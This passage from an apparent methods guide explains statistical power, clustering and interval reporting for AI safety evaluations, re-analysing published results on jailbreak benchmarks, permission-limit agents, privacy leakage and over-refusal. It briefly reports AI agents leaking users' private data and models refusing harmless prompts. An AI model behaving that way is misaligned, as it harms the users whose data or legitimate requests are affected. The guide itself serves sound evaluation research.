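Results reported "over six seeds" do not necessarily come from six trained models. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared ways of altering a model's internal activity while it runs, and did not train any model weights. Each of their six seeds split the prompts differently, into a set for constructing the intervention and 160 others for testing it. To get confidence intervals, they pooled the six sets of 160 paired outcomes and resampled all 960 as separate units.

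Such an interval covers the choice of test prompts and the randomness of single responses, for the six particular versions of each intervention. It does not properly cover the variation that would arise from constructing the versions again. All 160 outcomes in a split depend on the same version, so an unusually strong version would shift all of them together. Each split is therefore a cluster of 160 outcomes. A within-split correlation of only 0.01 would give a design effect of 2.6 and make the correct intervals about 60% wider. If some test prompts appear in more than one split, the 960 units also include repeats of the same prompt.

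The larger gaps would still be significant with wider intervals. For example, widening the published interval of 8.3 to 12.6 for a 10.4-point gap by 60% gives roughly 6.9 to 13.9. A 3.4-point gap that the paper marks as significant might not remain so. Luo and colleagues could check by calculating the gap separately in each split and applying a t-test to the six values, with a multiplier of 2.57. The result would apply to the procedure for constructing the interventions on that particular model. Because all six splits used the same trained model, they would need to train more to draw conclusions about other training runs.

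## How small a gap a few hundred prompts can show

After pairing and clustering, the comparison of methods A and B was inconclusive. The evaluator could have foreseen this by calculating the test's power. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true gap of a given size exists. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

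### From the standard error to the detectable gap

If the evaluator repeated the comparison on many new benchmarks, the observed gaps would form a bell curve centered on the true gap. A result is significant at the 5% level when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, half of the observed gaps would fall below that threshold, so the power would be only 50%.

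For 80% power, four fifths of the curve must lie above the threshold. A bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24. The next table applies both multipliers, 1.96 and 2.80, to the running example.

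| Treatment | Standard error | Observed gap needed for significance | True gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, prompts independent | 2.21 points | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Paired, prompts independent | 1.62 points | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Unpaired, clustered by request | 3.77 points | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Paired, clustered by request | 2.35 points | 4.6 | 6.6 |

The last row applies to claims about new requests. B would have to cut A's 10% rate to about 3.4% for the evaluator to be reasonably sure of a significant result. If B's true advantage is 4 points, the test has only a 40% chance of detecting it, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence against B.

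### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

If the prompts were independent, the observed gap of 4 points would be significant because it exceeds the threshold of 3.2, even though it is smaller than the detectable gap of 4.5. The threshold applies to the gap that the evaluator observes, while the detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the test reliably finds. The test finds smaller true gaps less often, detecting one of 4 points 70% of the time.

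A significant result from a test with low power probably overstates the true gap. An observed gap must exceed 3.2 points to be significant, so if B's true advantage is 2 points, every significant result in B's favour overstates it by at least 60%. The table shows the average overstatement for several true gaps, with the standard error held at 1.62 points.

| True gap | Chance of finding B significantly better | Average observed gap in those cases |
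|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 3.9 points |
| 2 points | 23% | 4.1 points |
| 4 points | 70% | 4.8 points |
| 6 points | 96% | 6.1 points |

The average in the last column hardly changes between true gaps of 1 and 2 points, because the threshold largely determines it. A reader who sees only significant results therefore can't tell a tiny improvement from a moderate one. When the true gap is 1 point, about one in 20 significant results favours the worse method.

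The same thing happens in practice on tests outside safety. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which video frames a model sees. On 200 questions, one combination of techniques appeared to raise accuracy by 6.5 points, but on the full set of 900 the gain was 1.7 points. Three of the four differences were larger on the 200 questions, by a factor of up to 3.8, and one changed sign. Lin estimates that the smallest gap 200 questions can detect is 8.3 to 10.4 points, although papers in this field often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

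Some of the shrinkage may instead be due to tuning, because Lin developed the method on those same 200 questions. In a second check that avoids this problem, Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the 900. In 35.8% of these sets, the measured effect had the opposite sign to the effect on all 900 questions.

### The detectable gap by discordant share

The standard error of a paired comparison depends mainly on how many prompts are discordant. If D is the discordant share and δ the true gap, the variance of a paired difference is D − δ². Putting this into the formula for the detectable gap gives an equation with δ on both sides, whose solution is

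δ = 2.80 × √(D/(n + 7.85))

where 7.85 is the square of the multiplier before rounding. The table gives the result in percentage points for independent prompts.

| Discordant share | 200 prompts | 300 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 8% (running example) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.7 (impossible) | 2.3 (impossible) | 1.8 |

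When prompts share source requests, the evaluator multiplies these figures by the square root of the design effect of the difference. In the running example, that factor is √2.1, or 1.45, which raises 4.5 points to 6.6.

Two cells in the last row contain impossible values because the gap can't exceed the discordant share. If the methods disagree on 2% of prompts and every disagreement counts against A, the gap is 2 points. A detectable gap of 2.3 points at that share means the normal approximation no longer works, and the evaluator has to calculate the power from exact probabilities.

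The exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant prompts to give p < 0.05. With 300 prompts and a 2% chance that each is discordant, the average number is six. The chance of getting six or more is 56%, so the test's power can be no higher than that. The mid-p version needs only five, which raises the limit to 72%.

For 80% power, the exact test needs an average of about 7.9 discordant prompts, even if they all count against A. The smallest gap it can reliably detect is therefore about 3.9 percentage points with 200 prompts, 2.6 with 300 and 1.6 with 500, however much the methods agree on other prompts.

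In less extreme cases, the evaluator can estimate the power by simulation. A program assigns each of n imaginary prompts to "only A fails", "only B fails" or "both agree", using the shares that the evaluator expects, and then runs the planned test. After thousands of repetitions, the proportion of significant results is the estimated power. The library by Chandrahas includes a sample-size function, but its default formula is for two separate sets of prompts. Its simulation option lets the evaluator set how much of the prompts' difficulty the two models share. Chandrahas calls that setting a simplification and its results only indicative.

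### Planning from a pilot

Turning the formula around gives the number of independent prompts needed to find a gap of δ with 80% power:

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²)/δ²

If 8% of prompts are discordant, as in the running example, detecting a true gap of 4 points takes about 385 prompts. Allowing for clustering raises this to about 810 prompts, which would require 162 source requests in five templates each, instead of the evaluator's 60.

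A small pilot can estimate D, but only roughly. Suppose 8 of 100 unrelated pilot prompts are discordant and the evaluator wants to find a gap of 3 points. The formula gives 690 prompts, but the Wilson interval for 8 out of 100 runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, and those limits correspond to about 350 and 1,300 prompts. A cautious evaluator would plan for a discordant share in the upper half of the interval. The evaluator could instead start with the best guess and re-estimate D partway through, counting all discordant prompts together without checking which method did better on them. Without knowing which method is ahead, the evaluator isn't tempted to stop early on a lucky result.

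The target gap δ should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as which method to deploy, rather than the gap observed in the pilot. The pilot's gap is very noisy, and if it happens to be too large, the evaluator will plan too small a study.

If no pilot is possible, the evaluator can use the pattern Wang noticed as a rule of thumb, taking the standard error of a single model's score as an estimate of the standard error of the difference between two models. With an average harmful-response rate of 8% on 300 prompts, the rule gives a detectable gap of 4.4 points, close to the 4.5 calculated from the data. The rule can fail for a safety method that changes the model's behaviour on many prompts.

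### Halving a rare harm

Small gaps become unavoidable when harm is rare, since a method that halves a 1% rate improves it by only half a point. If each method answers different prompts, the number needed per method is

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ²

Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per method with a two-sided test, the figure Kaur gives. A one-sided test, which can only show that B is better, takes 3,679.

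Using the same prompts for both methods helps only to the extent that they fail on the same prompts. In the best case, B fails only on prompts where A also fails. The discordant share is then 0.5%, so it takes about 1,600 prompts to get the 7.9 discordant ones that the exact test needs. If A fails on only half of the prompts where B fails, the test needs about 3,100 prompts. If the failures are unrelated, the number goes back to about 4,670. For a harm rate of 0.1%, these prompt counts are roughly ten times as large.

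Kaur also calculated the power of eight existing test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate. At an assumed harm rate of 1%, none reached 80% power. The table shows four of the suites. Its last column gives the power of the exact two-sided McNemar test in the best paired case.

| Suite | Prompts | Power according to Kaur | Best paired case |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 14.9% | under 1% |
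| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 2% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 5% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% | 95% |

Pairing helps a great deal with 2,100 prompts but has little useful effect with AdvBench's 520. Even the best paired case on AdvBench produces an average of only 2.6 discordant prompts, and the exact test needs at least six. Kaur's figures for the small suites are higher partly because they match a one-sided test. A two-sided test on separate prompts would have about 15% power on AdvBench.

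These percentages depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the harm rate falls from 8% to 4%, half of the eight suites have adequate power. Kaur calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative" and applies them to every suite, including the multiple-choice SafetyBench and the harmless prompts of XSTest. The over-refusal rates of GPT-4 and Llama 2 on XSTest were far above 1%, so the 14.9% describes a comparison few people would make. The assumption is more realistic for AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither suite can show that one well-trained model is twice as safe as another.

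### What repeated responses can add

Averaging several responses to each prompt can also lower the detectable gap. Wang calculates the effect on HumanEval for a typical pair of models that solve about half of its 164 questions. The middle column below gives Wang's figures, and the last column gives them converted to 80% power.

| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 | True gap found 80% of the time |
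|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 11 points | 16 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one response | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 2 to 4 points | 3 to 6 points |

Wang calls the middle column the minimum detectable difference, but the figures are 1.96 standard errors, so the test would miss a true gap of that size half the time. This matters when using the table to decide how many questions to write.

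Pairing and averaging remove different sources of noise, so using both helps a great deal, while either alone helps a little. In paired comparisons on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was less than half the standard error from variation in the responses. Averaging enough responses per question could therefore cut the smallest detectable gap there by more than half.

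Miller gives a similar example with invented variances. On a test with 198 questions, raising the number of responses per question from 1 to 10 lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited responses would lower it only to 6.6, because the variance between questions remains. Miller's inputs are inconsistent, because the variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models' chances of success implies a correlation of one third between the models, but the example states 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the gaps for 1 and 10 responses are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

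The slip also affects Miller's advice on the size of new tests. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap when there is no response noise, and recommends at least 1,000. The stated correlation would reduce 969 to about 727, which happens to be close to the 690 prompts the running example needs for the same gap. Neither number is a useful target for rare harms, because a model with a 1% harmful-response rate can't improve by 3 points.

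### The detectable gaps in two safety studies

Some recent safety papers publish detectable gaps along with their results. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents respect limits on what a user may do. Each item is a pair of scenarios containing the same request, which the agent should carry out in one and refuse in the other. An agent passes the item only if it gets both right. The benchmark has 45 items for each of three kinds of attack. The study used the exact McNemar test on the 45 items to compare each model's pass rate with and without information about who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do.

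For each comparison, the study gives the gap detectable at the observed number of discordant items: 12.4 points for 6 discordant items, 18.5 for 10, 26.6 for 20 and 42.4 if all 45 are discordant. A planner doesn't know this number before the run and has to allow for getting fewer than six, so the smaller gaps at low counts don't mean that a comparison with few disagreements is more sensitive. With that allowance, 45 items have 80% power only for gaps of at least 17 points, even if every disagreement favours the same condition. A true gap of 12.4 points would produce a significant result only about half the time.

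Siu and colleagues ran 270 tests, of which 136 were significant. In nine of those, the observed effect was smaller than the comparison's detectable gap. For example, telling GPT-5.4 what the session permitted raised its pass rate on one kind of attack by 15.6 points, with eight items gained and one lost (p = 0.039), while the detectable gap was 16.3 points. Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat such results with care, which is sensible because the results probably overstate the true effect.

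The study describes the other 127 significant results as adequately powered, but an observed effect can't establish that, because it can exceed the detectable gap by chance even when the true gap is smaller. In the running example with independent prompts and a true gap of 2 points, about a quarter of the significant results would show a gap above 4.5. This hardly matters for the study's main findings, since many of the effects are 40 to 70 points and almost all the discordant items differ in the same direction. It matters more for the smaller effects and the non-significant ones. Giving Grok 4.20 all the available information raised its pass rate on one attack by 11.1 points, but with 45 items the interval ran from −2.2 to 24.4, which is compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

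*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses 117 privacy scenarios. In each, an agent that works across a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps has to send someone the relevant information and leave out private details. The study reports a detectable gap between agents of 11.7 points at 80% power and 14.8 at 95%.

The detectable gap of 11.7 points is too low for the test named in the study, a comparison of two separate groups. The figure comes from a formula for comparing one group of 117 with a fixed, known rate, which leaves out the uncertainty in the second agent's score. Including that uncertainty raises the detectable gap to about 16 points. A paired test could lower the gap again, because every agent faced the same scenarios. The gap would be 11.7 points if two agents disagreed on about 22% of the scenarios, but the published leakage rates do not show how often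 they disagreed.

Clustering increases the smallest gap the study can detect. The 117 scenarios are variants of 28 hand-written seeds, but the power calculation treats them as unrelated. If scores from the same seed had a correlation of 0.2, the smallest detectable gap in an unpaired comparison would rise from 16 points to about 21. The largest contrast in the study remains clear after all these corrections. Among runs in which the agent attempted the task, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked private information in 14.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. But the study can't reliably rank agents with similar scores, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which leaked in 13.7% and 18.8% of all scenarios.

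Goel and Gurevych also report retrospective power, which treats the observed gap as if it were the true one. This adds nothing to the p-value, since a larger observed gap gives both a smaller p-value and a higher retrospective power, and it makes a lucky result look well planned. They report a retrospective power of 99.7% for their finding that Opus 4.7 leaks more often when it operates the apps through their real interface (43% instead of 14%). The calculation uses the 50 scenarios in that part of the study, but the 43% comes from the 14 runs in which the agent got far enough to count. Comparing those 14 runs with the roughly 115 behind the 14% gives a power of about 65%. Goel and Gurevych do warn that the small number of runs makes the size of this increase imprecise.

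### Requests, templates or responses

An evaluator with money for more testing can write new source requests, add templates or collect more responses to the existing prompts. For R requests in T templates with K responses per prompt, the variance of the paired gap is

V_R/R + V_T/T + V_RT/(RT) + V_response/(RTK)

V_R, V_T and V_RT again refer to requests, templates and their combinations, but here they are variances of the difference between the methods. V_response is the combined response noise of both methods. More responses reduce only the last term.

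In the running example, an analysis of variance gives 0.022 for V_R and 0.057 for the sum of V_RT and V_response. Separating those two would take more than one response per prompt, so suppose that V_response is 0.040 and V_RT is 0.017, and that the true gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table compares ways to double the total number of responses across both methods from 600 to 1,200.

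| Design | Detectable gap, same templates | Detectable gap, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 60 requests × 5 templates | 6.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Two responses per prompt | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Ten templates instead of five | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 120 requests instead of 60 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 600 requests, each in one of 5 templates | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 600 requests, each in one of 20 templates | 3.2 | 3.7 |

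Adding new requests is by far the best use of extra responses. Even with the original 600 responses, putting 300 different requests into one template each would have lowered the detectable gap for the same templates from 6.6 to 4.5 points. Adding templates helps mainly with claims about wordings outside the benchmark. The figures in the last column are somewhat too low, because a sample of only five templates requires a larger multiplier than 2.80.

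The table ignores the cost of writing requests, which can be much higher than the cost of another response. Suppose each new request costs c_R to write and check, and each prompt costs c_P to run and judge under both methods. For a claim about the same templates, with one response per prompt, the most efficient number of prompts per request is

√[(c_R/c_P) × (V_RT + V_response)/V_R]

If the two costs are equal, this gives 1.6 prompts per request. If a new request costs ten times as much as another prompt, it gives about five, as in the running example. An evaluator who cannot get more requests gains little by collecting more responses, because even an unlimited number would lower the detectable gap for the same templates only from 6.6 to 5.8 points.

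## Reporting results and checking published ones

After comparing A and B, the evaluator has to report enough for readers to repeat the calculations and try other assumptions. A percentage with an unlabelled margin doesn't let them do this. For method A, "10% ± 3.4" could show a 95% interval that treats the 300 prompts as independent, or one standard error clustered by source request. Both margins are 3.4 points, but the second implies a 95% interval about twice as wide.

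### What to publish

The table gives the minimum, filled in for the running example.

| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Claim | New requests of this kind in the same five templates |
| Unit and counts | Prompts: A 30 of 300, B 18 of 300, no missing verdicts |
| Clusters | 60 source requests with five prompts each |
| Responses | One per prompt under each method |
| Rates | A 10% (5.1% to 18.6%), B 6% (3.5% to 10.1%); 95% Wilson intervals with effective sample sizes |
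| Discordant table | Both harmful 12, only A 18, only B 6, neither 264 |
| Gap | 4.0 points (−0.7 to 8.7); 95% interval, paired, clustered by request, corrected for 60 clusters |
| Item-level scores | A file with one row per response, labelled by prompt, request and template |

An evaluator who compares training methods should add the number of models trained with each.

The item-level file matters most, because readers can use it to calculate the other figures and to group the prompts differently. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, the evaluator can publish identifiers and scores without the text. The next best option is a table of counts per source request, like the one that introduced the running example. That table's six rows are enough to calculate the clustered standard errors of both rates and of the gap. An evaluator who can publish neither the file nor such a table should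 at least give exact counts, the discordant table and the number of clusters.

Miller suggests a shorter set of entries. One table gives the number of questions, the number of clusters and each score with its standard error in brackets. Another gives the difference between each pair of models, with its standard error, 95% interval and the correlation between their scores. For 0/1 scores, readers can recover the discordant table from this correlation and the two failure rates. If A fails on 10% of prompts, B fails on 6% and the correlation is 0.48, both fail on 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.48 × √(0.0900 × 0.0564) = 4.0% of prompts, or 12 of 300.

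The correlation also lets readers check a paired standard error against the two single ones:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

In Miller's fictional results for HumanEval, standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64 give a standard error of 2.6 points for the paired difference, but the table prints 2.1. The difference between the two models is not significant with either value, but readers could not have found the mistake without the correlation. The format works less well for rates near 0% or 100%, because readers will use the standard error to build a Wald interval, which is unreliable at those rates. It also omits the number of responses per prompt.

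Kaur designed a longer template, with 22 fields, for tests that find no harmful answers. Developers would complete it once for each harm category. It includes the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and an upper limit that allows for clustering. Kaur writes that developers already have all the data it needs, but this is doubtful for the two fields for how often the test procedure draws harmful answers from unsafe models and from safe ones. Kaur concedes that both rates have to be estimated and that the rate for safe models is harder to estimate. For a fixed set of prompts, the fields for counts, units and clusters are the most useful.

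The template's formula for effective sample size, n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], wrongly uses the number of responses per prompt as m, which should be the number of units counted in n that share a cluster. For the Claude 2 model card, with 328 prompts and five responses to each, the template's formula would give an effective sample size of 109 if the correlation between responses were 0.5, even if all 328 prompts were unrelated. The template should have a separate entry for the number of prompts per cluster.

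### Working back from a percentage

A reader can rebuild an interval by multiplying the published rate by the number of prompts, rounding to a whole number and entering that count in the Wilson formula. For example, a rate of 15.2% on the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest means 38 wrong refusals, which gives a Wilson interval of 11.3% to 20.2%.

Rounding matters for low rates. A reported "1% of 300 prompts" could mean two, three or four harmful answers, which give Wilson upper limits from 2.4% to 3.4%.

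The count also has to be a whole number, so readers can easily check for errors. Each XSTest prompt is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a published rate of 15.0% would be impossible if every prompt had one 0/1 score. Likely explanations would be missing verdicts, several responses per prompt or a typo.

A reader can interpret an unlabelled margin by comparing it with √(p(1 − p)/n). A margin of about that size is probably one standard error, and one about twice that size is probably half the width of a 95% interval. A much smaller margin suggests that the evaluator averaged or pooled several responses per prompt. Clustering can make any of these readings wrong, as it does for A's 3.4 points.

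Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that an error bar of one standard error either way captures the true value only about 68% of the time, although readers tend to assume it is nearly certain to. Two such bars can be clearly apart even when the 95% intervals overlap. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably with colour that fades towards the 99% and 99.9% limits rather than a hard edge.

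### Bounding the error of a gap

Two rates measured on the same prompts do not determine the paired standard error, but they do limit it. The discordant share can't be smaller than the gap or larger than the sum of the two rates (as long as that sum is below 100%). With δ for the gap,

smallest standard error = √((δ − δ²)/n)

largest standard error = √((p_A + p_B − δ²)/n)

For A and B, the smallest and largest possible standard errors are 1.13 and 2.30 points. The 4-point gap is between 1.7 and 3.5 standard errors from zero, so a reader with only the two rates can't tell whether it is significant. If the prompts are independent, the gap is significant when both methods fail on at least six of the same prompts. The reader would not need the discordant table if the gap were significant even with the largest standard error.

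The reader can then ask how strong the clustering would have to be to overturn a significant result. Clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so the result stops being significant when

ρ = [(δ/(1.96 × SE))² − 1]/(m − 1)

Here SE is the paired standard error for independent prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the differences on two prompts from the same request. For A and B, with SE = 1.62 points and five prompts per request, the interval includes zero once ρ reaches about 0.15. The clustered interval includes zero because the actual ρ is 0.28. A reader without the item-level scores could still see that 0.15 is a modest correlation for five versions of one question, and treat the result as fragile.

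If the gap is more than 1.96 × √m unclustered standard errors from zero, where m is the number of prompts per request, it stays significant at the 5% level however strongly results within a request are correlated. With five prompts per request, the threshold is 4.4 standard errors.

### A system card with rates near 0% and 100%

Anthropic's 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 reports an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%). For rare events, the standard error is close to √k/n, where k is the number of events and n is the number of requests, so the rate divided by its standard error is roughly √k. If the margin were one standard error, k would be (0.08/0.09)², or 0.8, which is impossible because a rate above zero requires at least one refusal. If the margin is 1.96 standard errors, k is 3.0. The figures are therefore consistent with three wrong refusals in about 3,800 requests, assuming independent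 requests with one response each.

The Wilson interval for 3 of 3,800 is 0.03% to 0.23%. The published margin gives −0.01% to 0.17%, so its upper end is too low.

The same card reports a harmless-response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on harmful requests. If this margin is also 1.96 standard errors, it implies about 5,600 requests and 69 harmful responses. The Wilson interval is 98.43% to 99.02%, almost the same as the published 98.47% to 99.05%, because 69 harmful responses are enough for the textbook formula to work well. Clustering could change the margin much more than the choice of formula does. If the requests came in groups of five with method A's correlation of 0.7, the margin would be about 0.57 points instead of 0.29.

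Comparisons between models need more than these margins. In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic writes that the model "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" in a group of evaluations that includes those for its usage policy. This is a claim of equivalence, so it needs an equivalence margin and a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose two models both had Opus 4.1's harmless-response rate and standard error, and were tested on separate sets of prompts. The 90% interval for the difference would be ±0.34 points, which is small relative to the harmless-response rate of 98.76% but more than a quarter of the harmful-response rate of 1.24%.

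### A paper that reports intervals for each test set

Ma and colleagues, in *ShallowDefend*, give the number of dialogues in each test set and label their margins as half-widths of Wilson intervals, which makes their table easy to check. On MHJ, a set of 537 human-written attacks, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model trained with the rule-based-reward version of their method gave safe answers in 75.2% ± 3.6 of dialogues. The best competing method on that set, MTSA, scored 70.9% ± 3.8. Because the intervals overlap, they conclude that the test does not distinguish the two methods.

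The published figures leave that question open. The two rates correspond to 133 and 156 unsafe answers, and the paired standard error could be anything from 0.9 to 3.2 points. If the failures were unrelated, the methods would disagree (one safe answer, one unsafe) on about 212 dialogues, and the 4.3-point gap would not be significant (p = 0.11). If they disagree on fewer than about 138, which requires a correlation of at least 0.35 between their scores, the gap is significant, assuming the dialogues are independent. A correlation that high is quite possible, since the correlation between A and B is 0.48. The discordant counts, which are the numbers of dialogues where only the first or only the second method gave an unsafe answer, would settle the question.

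Another pair from the same column shows more clearly how overlapping intervals can mislead. The version trained with an external judge scored 63.1% ± 4.0, so its interval ends at 67.1%, where MTSA's begins. An unpaired test still gives p = 0.006 in MTSA's favour.

The evidence for an advantage on AdvBench is much stronger. The rule-based version was safe in 97.1% of 516 dialogues, compared with 87.6% for MUSE-D, the strongest competitor. Even with the largest possible paired standard error, the gap is 5.7 standard errors from zero. If the results of the five attacks on each behaviour were also perfectly correlated, the gap would still be 2.5 standard errors from zero.

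One margin in the table does not fit the stated number of dialogues. On the 500-dialogue MultiBreak set, a method called X-Boundary scored 93.0% ± 3.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but 500 dialogues would give ±2.3. With 500 dialogues, a percentage of safe answers has to be a multiple of 0.2, yet three of the paper's other judges gave X-Boundary 72.3%, 73.3% and 90.7%. These rates fit 300 dialogues, with 217, 220 and 272 safe answers. Ma and colleagues disclose that they scored one other cell of the table on 300 dialogues, and they probably did the same here. In an unpaired test, the rule-based version's 3.6-point lead over X-Boundary has p = 0.01 with 500 dialogues and p = 0.03 with 300, so the smaller number would make the evidence weaker.

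### A paper that reports none

*Safety for Whom?*, a paper on training models to refuse manipulative political requests without refusing to discuss politics altogether, reports no confidence intervals and acknowledges this in an appendix. But it gives the size of every test set, so readers can calculate many of the intervals themselves.

One of its main results is that over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the training data contained harmless answers written by the model instead of an outside source. These rates correspond to 38 and 13 wrong refusals and have Wilson intervals of 11.3% to 20.2% and 3.1% to 8.7%. The paired standard error is between 1.9 and 2.8 points, so the 10-point gap is at least 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the two trained models clearly differ on prompts like these.

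It is less certain that the training data caused the difference, because changing only the random seed moved over-refusal by up to 8.0 points in the same study. A second pair of models, whose refusal data was prepared differently, supports the claim, since the same substitution lowered over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%.

Whether a smaller effect is significant depends more on clustering. Adding harmless political prompts to the training data reduced correct refusals on 1,539 harmful prompts from 1,414 (91.88%) to 1,350 (87.72%). The gap is at least 3.6 standard errors from zero if the prompts are independent, but the researchers generated them in a hierarchy of topics, subtopics and points, so they may not be. At that minimum, which is the worst case for pairing, a correlation of 0.27 between differences within a subtopic would make the result non-significant with ten prompts per subtopic.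 With 25 prompts, a correlation of 0.10 would be enough. The researchers kept the subtopic of each prompt, so they could calculate the clustered standard error without running the models again.

Averages over several benchmarks are harder to check. The lowest unsafe-response rate in the paper, 0.14%, is the simple average of the rates on sets of 602, 313 and 2,000 prompts, so one unsafe response on the smallest set raises the average more than six times as much as one on the largest. The 0.14% could come from three, four or six unsafe responses in total, and publishing the count for each set would show which.

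The same appendix shows why a report should include the number of missing verdicts. The evaluation code counts a judge's output as a non-refusal if the output lacks the expected wording, and the code does not record how often this happens. On XSTest, such errors would make over-refusal look lower than it is.

### Tables that compare many methods

The more methods a table compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times, and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26.5% if the six tests were independent, but pairs that share a model tend to give related results.

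The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it lowered the share with a false finding to 4.2%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but finds at least as many real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The table uses invented p-values for six comparisons.

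| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Significant after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.006 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | No |

Without correction, five comparisons would be significant. Bonferroni keeps two and Holm keeps four. Holm's cutoffs can rise safely because, if k of the comparisons involve no true difference, the procedure can make its first false finding only when one of those k p-values is below 0.05/k. The chance of that is at most 5%.

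In *ShallowDefend*, the version trained with an external judge on Qwen3-8B was safe in 87.6% ± 1.1 of dialogues on average, and MUSE-D in 85.7% ± 1.2. Ma and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but an unpaired test gives p = 0.02. The table contains 14 comparisons between their two versions and the seven baselines, so Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.0036, and this difference doesn't meet it. It does pass Holm's correction, because the other 13 differences have much smaller p-values and the largest p-value only has to be below 0.05.

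In Mandujano Reyes's real data on six models, five pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either correction. For one of those three, a regression analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so whether that pair differed significantly depended on the choice between two reasonable analyses.

This was the corrected regression, which had a term for each question. The first version had a term only for each subject and lost the benefit of pairing. Every model answers questions from every subject, so a subject's difficulty already cancels when two models are compared.

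Even the corrected regression would give the wrong standard error for the running example. It assumes that a source request shifts both methods' scores equally, so that this shift also cancels in the difference. This would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, as for independent prompts, instead of 2.35. The evaluator also needs a term that lets the gap between methods vary between source requests. Mandujano Reyes presents the regression as equivalent to Miller's clustered formula for two models, but this is true only with that term. The term matters little in the six-model study if we treat the 14 subjects as fixed categories.

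Mandujano Reyes also recommends first testing whether any of the models differ. This overall test is informative, but it can't replace the correction. If one model is much worse than the rest, the test will be significant, but the comparisons among the others will still need correcting.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unpublished ones. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models, using only their published accuracies on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The unadjusted p-values, calculated from the published accuracies, are only about 0.02 to 0.03, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone. The adjusted values are equal because Holm's method never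 gives a comparison a lower adjusted p-value than one with a smaller unadjusted p-value. Because the individual answers were not public, the tests were unpaired, and pairing might well have made all three gaps significant.

### Current practice and software

Most evaluators publish much less than these checks require. Arawjo cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which included any statistical test. In a preliminary look at nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harmful-response rate, and none that described how the prompts were related.

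Developers who show error bars often don't explain them. Arawjo found unlabelled margins on results from the data company Scale AI. Anthropic noted that its error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems", but didn't give a confidence level. If that phrase means resampling several responses to the same problem, the bars cover only the randomness of the responses and leave out the choice of problems. Arawjo found only one report with 95% intervals as error bars, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

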